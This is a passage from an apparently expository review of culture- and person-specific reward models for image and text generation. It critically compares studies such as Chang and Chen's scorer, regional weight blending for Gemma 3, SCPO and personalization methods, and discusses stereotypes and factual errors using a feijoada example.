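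Chang and Chen kept most of Phi's weights fixed and trained about 7% of the total with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They compared the trained model with existing scorers, including VQAScore, which is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Scorer | Pairs ranked correctly | Correlation with human scores | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
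| CLIPScore | 52.6% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| PickScore | 68.0% | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| VQAScore | 76.8% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| New reward model | 83.5% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The same four image generators made the pictures in the training and test pairs, and the same national pools rated them. If the researchers also split the pairs without keeping each prompt's pictures together, the model could have seen some of the test pictures during training. The other scorers had no training on these ratings, and Chang and Chen accept that this may explain part of the gap.

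In the paper's own comparisons, a version without the step that looks back at early details still scored 81.1%, so training on these ratings probably contributed more than the new architecture. VQAScore had almost the same Kendall's tau. The 83.5% has a sampling error of about 3 points either way because there were only about 500 test pairs.

Accuracy fell to 74.7% without the instruction about culture, but the researchers removed it only at test time, from a model trained with it. The unfamiliar input may have caused part of the drop, even if the instruction had taught the model nothing about customs.

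The model has no input for the user's cultural group, so it gives the same picture and prompt the same score for everyone. Prompts usually identify the country, as in "at a Brazilian home", and raters judged only pictures of their own country. The model therefore learns what Brazilians expect in pictures of Brazil and what Japanese people expect in pictures of Japan. This makes sense for customs, because a Canadian who asks for a Japanese festival presumably wants a convincing one too. It also avoids the need to guess who the user is, but it can't help when two groups want different things from the same picture.

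Chang and Chen haven't used the scores to train an image generator, and whether doing so would improve the pictures is still an open question. Their model takes 0.21 seconds per picture, compared with 2.82 for VQAScore, which would make such training faster.

### Blending regional and global weights

Cahyawijaya and colleagues applied the blended design to Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. They blended the model that answers users, not a reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about blending reward models.

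The researchers gathered pictures and text from Southeast Asia and translated English training data into the region's languages. They then filtered the data with UnifiedReward, even though it agreed poorly with regional raters, and trained a regional version of Gemma. The table shows average scores on question-answering tests about pictures.

| Regional share of the blend | Southeast Asian average | Global average |
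|---|---|---|
| 0% (original Gemma 3) | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| 5% | 63.7 | 64.3 |
| 10% | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| 70% | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| 100% (regional model alone) | 42.2 | 42.1 |

A 10% blend raised the regional average by 7.5 points without lowering the global average. The regional model alone did badly even on Southeast Asian questions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues think training on a small regional dataset damaged abilities the original model had learned from much more varied data, and blending restored them.

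Over 90% of the regional gain came from SEA-VQA, a test of Southeast Asian culture, where the score rose from 41.0 to 61.7. Scores on the other two tests rose less, by 1.7 points on general cultural questions and 0.1 on questions about food.

The SEA-VQA result is odd because the regional model scored only 41.9% alone, about the same as Gemma, yet blending the two produced a model that scored 62%. If the regional model were supplying knowledge that Gemma lacked, it should have outscored Gemma. The blend may instead have changed how Gemma answers this kind of question. The regional model was sensitive to format, since its score fell to 21.6% when the researchers trained it with multiple-choice questions from one dataset instead of open-ended ones.

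Native speakers also judged the answers, and they rated the regional model much higher than its test scores would suggest. On a scale where 3 means a model always ranked first of the three, the regional model scored 2.23 on Southeast Asian questions, the 10% blend 2.22 and the original Gemma 2.09. Filipino raters strongly preferred the regional model (2.75) to the blend (1.88). But on global questions the regional model was clearly the worst, at 1.18.

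The best blend depends on a, the importance given to global performance. The researchers set a to 0.43, based on an index of how much contact people in the region have with people in other countries. This is better than picking a number to suit the results, but contact with foreigners is a poor guide to how much quality on local questions a Thai user would give up for better answers about Brazil. With this value, the blend and the original had nearly equal combined human scores, 2.31 and 2.29.

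The same method also helped an image generator a little. Cahyawijaya and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL on regional pictures and blended 25% of the result with the original. On a scale from 1 to 3, people's average ratings rose from 1.49 to 1.57 for correctness and from 1.68 to 1.77 for naturalness. The regional generator alone scored lower than the original on both.

### Country-specific rewards for text

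Researchers have gone further with country-specific rewards for text. They did not test the methods below on images.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, used PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. It left out the United States and the United Kingdom because it treated them as representing majority opinion.

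Their method, SCPO, starts with a general reward model, which scores both answers in each of a country's preference pairs. SCPO first removes the pairs on which the general model already agrees with the country's annotators, because those pairs have little new to teach. Then it multiplies the loss for each remaining pair by a weight:

weight = min(1, exp((G(y₊) − G(y₋)) / T))

G is the general model's score, and T controls how sharply the weights fall as disagreement grows. With T at 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.67 if the general model gives the local choice a 40% chance of winning, and 0.11 if the chance is 10%. The country's model therefore learns most from mild disagreements. Oh and colleagues argue that strong disagreements are more likely to be mistakes or extreme opinions.

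The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries, using the smaller of two general models. The general model scores zero in the last column by definition.

| Reward model | All of a country's test pairs | Only pairs where the country disagreed with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | 0% |
| Trained on all the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Trained only on disagreements | 46.9% | 63.0% |
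| SCPO | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| SCPO with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico, where SCPO raised accuracy to 67.7%, from 60.9% with ordinary training on Mexican data. In the other six countries, the same version was on average 0.4 points less accurate than ordinary training. The tuned version improved on ordinary training in five of the seven countries, but its average gain across all seven was only 1.3 points. It was hardly better at predicting preferences specific to a country, so most of its extra accuracy came from predicting other preferences.

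With a larger general model, SCPO's best average was 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. The test sets contained about 15% of each country's participants, which could be as few as three or four people in the smallest samples. These results are weak evidence that the method helps, but they show that some versions learn far more of a country's distinctive preferences than others.

SCPO's weights could discount correct judgments of images. Suppose a general scorer scores a picture of sushi far above a correct picture of New Year osechi because sushi is more typical of its training data. A Japanese annotator who chose the osechi would be right, but SCPO would give that choice little weight because the scorer strongly favoured the sushi. This could happen often, since PickScore and HPSv2 seem to favour typical pictures over correct ones.

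In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to write criteria suited to the culture before it judges two answers, a method they call "Think-as-Locals". The model receives a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus a bonus that depends on how much its criteria raised the probability of the correct verdict.

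Zhang and colleagues tested Think-as-Locals on questions about ten cultures, where a model had to pick the one suitable answer out of four. On the three-language subset, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. But a rival method reached 75.5% after training on the same data, so most of the gain probably came from the data. When they edited some answers, weaker reward models' scores changed more with the wording or language than with the custom described. Think-as-Locals reduced this problem.

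No local people write the criteria, despite the name. The method draws on what the model has already learned about a culture, so it can improve how the model uses that knowledge but can't add a custom absent from its training data.

Part of the training data came from *CARE*, in which Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They trained four language models directly on these preferences, without a separate reward model. Average scores rose for every model in all three languages, though some gains were close to zero. The ratings also worked better than general preference datasets 3 to 17 times as large.

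A small amount of good local data can therefore be very useful, but it can also give a few people a great deal of influence. Two annotators supplied the ratings for Arab culture. They agreed closely with a third (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86), probably because many of the questions have right answers and the models answering them varied widely in ability. High agreement about facts and customs doesn't show that two people can represent Arab taste in pictures.

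### Stereotypes, individuals and guesses

Group-specific rewards can reinforce stereotypes. A reward model trained on what distinguishes Mexicans' preferences from everyone else's may exaggerate the differences, and training an image generator on its scores could make every picture for Mexican users look conspicuously Mexican. The SCPO results give this concern some support. Models trained only on the pairs where a country disagreed with the general model predicted that country's preferences less accurately than chance. People in these countries share most preferences with everyone else, so a reward based only on the differences exaggerates them.

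Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the shared preferences in the training data and testing the model on everything a group chose. But this doesn't protect minorities within a country. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that national averages can hide their views, and say their "country-specific" pairs shouldn't count as evidence of authentic cultural values. They also warn that people could use the same technique to tailor persuasion or misinformation to a region.

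A related objection is that individuals differ far more than group averages do. Age, gender, ethnicity and birthplace together explained only about 2% of the variation in DIVE's harm ratings. Nationality may also be the wrong way to group people by taste. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) found that people's ratings of photographs barely differed by gender, but differed more clearly by education and experience of photography.

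How much raters differ from one another also depends on who they are. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) reports on 129 university students in Japan and China who rated artworks that another group had already rated. By the paper's main measures, the students differed from one another only a quarter to a third as much as the earlier raters did. The smaller number of raters didn't explain the gap. An estimate of individual differences from one group may therefore be badly wrong for another.

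If individuals matter most, a reward model could learn from each user's own choices. Researchers have tried several ways to do this:

- *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that looks at pictures a user has chosen and rejected, infers what that person cares about, and judges new pictures accordingly.
- *Personalize at Test Time* learns how much weight each user gives to five existing scores, including colourfulness, PickScore and the LAION predictor. It can only mix what those scorers already measure, so no set of weights would help if none of them notices a missing sacred fire.
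- *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) replaces demographic labels with a short written description of a person's relevant values, which the person can supply or a model can infer from their ratings.

Reward models personalized to individual users have so far brought only modest gains. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with 15 people rating each picture. They trained a model to predict each person's rating from the picture, the prompt, the person's demographics and their past ratings, with squared error as the loss. For new users who had supplied a few ratings, the model was right 66.3% of the time about which of two pictures they would rate higher.

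HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user, reached 64.3%, and the LAION predictor 51.1%. HPSv3 hadn't been trained on these pictures, so even the 2-point gain over it may not all come from personalisation. People clearly differ, but their differences are hard to predict from a handful of ratings. Group averages could therefore be a useful starting point for new users, if the difference between groups is large and well measured.

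Users may also not want a system to guess their culture. A guess from a name, language or location will often be wrong for migrants, travellers and people with several backgrounds, and some people would object even to a correct guess. In the market photo example, with equal numbers of users from each group, if the system guesses correctly more than 60% of the time, more users get the description they prefer than if everyone were given A. But users whose culture it guesses wrongly would get the description they prefer only 25% of the time, compared with 55% without guessing.

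The best approach is to ask users what they want described. This doesn't require them to reveal where they come from, though they may leave out what they take for granted. If a request names a culture, as most prompts in the ten-country study did, the system can follow the request and ignore the user's background.

### Peas in the feijoada

Some disagreements between groups are about facts, and a majority can be wrong about them. Chang and Chen discuss a picture meant to show friends eating feijoada, a Brazilian bean stew, at home in Brazil. The stew in the picture is a brownish liquid with what look like green peas. A Brazilian rater objected that traditional feijoada contains black beans and no peas. The reward model scored this picture 0.87 and the preferred picture 1.38. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply a 62% chance that people would prefer the second. The model ranked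 the pictures correctly, but with little confidence given that the mistake was fairly plain.

If annotators in another country have never eaten feijoada, and 80% of them choose the picture with peas because it has nicer lighting, a reward model for that country would learn to accept the peas. Users there would be worse off, since people who have never seen the dish are the most likely to be misled. A group-specific reward therefore shouldn't follow a group's factual errors. For facts, developers should use the same standard for everyone and rely on annotators who know the subject.

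Local majorities can be wrong too. Cooks in Bahia, in north-eastern Brazil, often use brown beans, so raters recruited mainly in Rio de Janeiro could reject an accurate image of a Bahian feijoada. Developers need to check raters' judgments against other evidence, such as recipes and the judgments of raters from several regions, instead of just counting votes.

The same rater also complained that the room didn't look typically Brazilian. Brazilian homes vary a great deal by region and income, so this complaint is less factual than it sounds. A reward that followed it closely would push every picture of a Brazilian home towards the same room. It is safer to penalise things that would be out of place in almost any Brazilian home than to reward the most typical home.

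Suppose the stew is identified correctly, but two people disagree about how to describe the picture. One wants the description to start with the friends, including who is laughing and who is serving, while the other wants it to start with the table, including the pot, the rice and the sliced oranges. Both descriptions are accurate and differ only in emphasis, which is the kind of disagreement a group-specific reward is best suited to follow. Developers would first need evidence that the group prefers to receive descriptions with a particular emphasis. A user's explicit request, or the page where the picture appears, should still override the group's default.

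Two people who agree on the stew and the description may still disagree about whether the picture is attractive. One likes its warm, glossy light, and the other would prefer something closer to a phone snapshot. A person's own choices are a better guide to this kind of taste than their nationality, and a group average should only be a first guess that the user can easily change.

To apply a different rule to each kind of disagreement, developers would have to ask annotators about accuracy, emphasis and appeal separately, and train a separate score for each.
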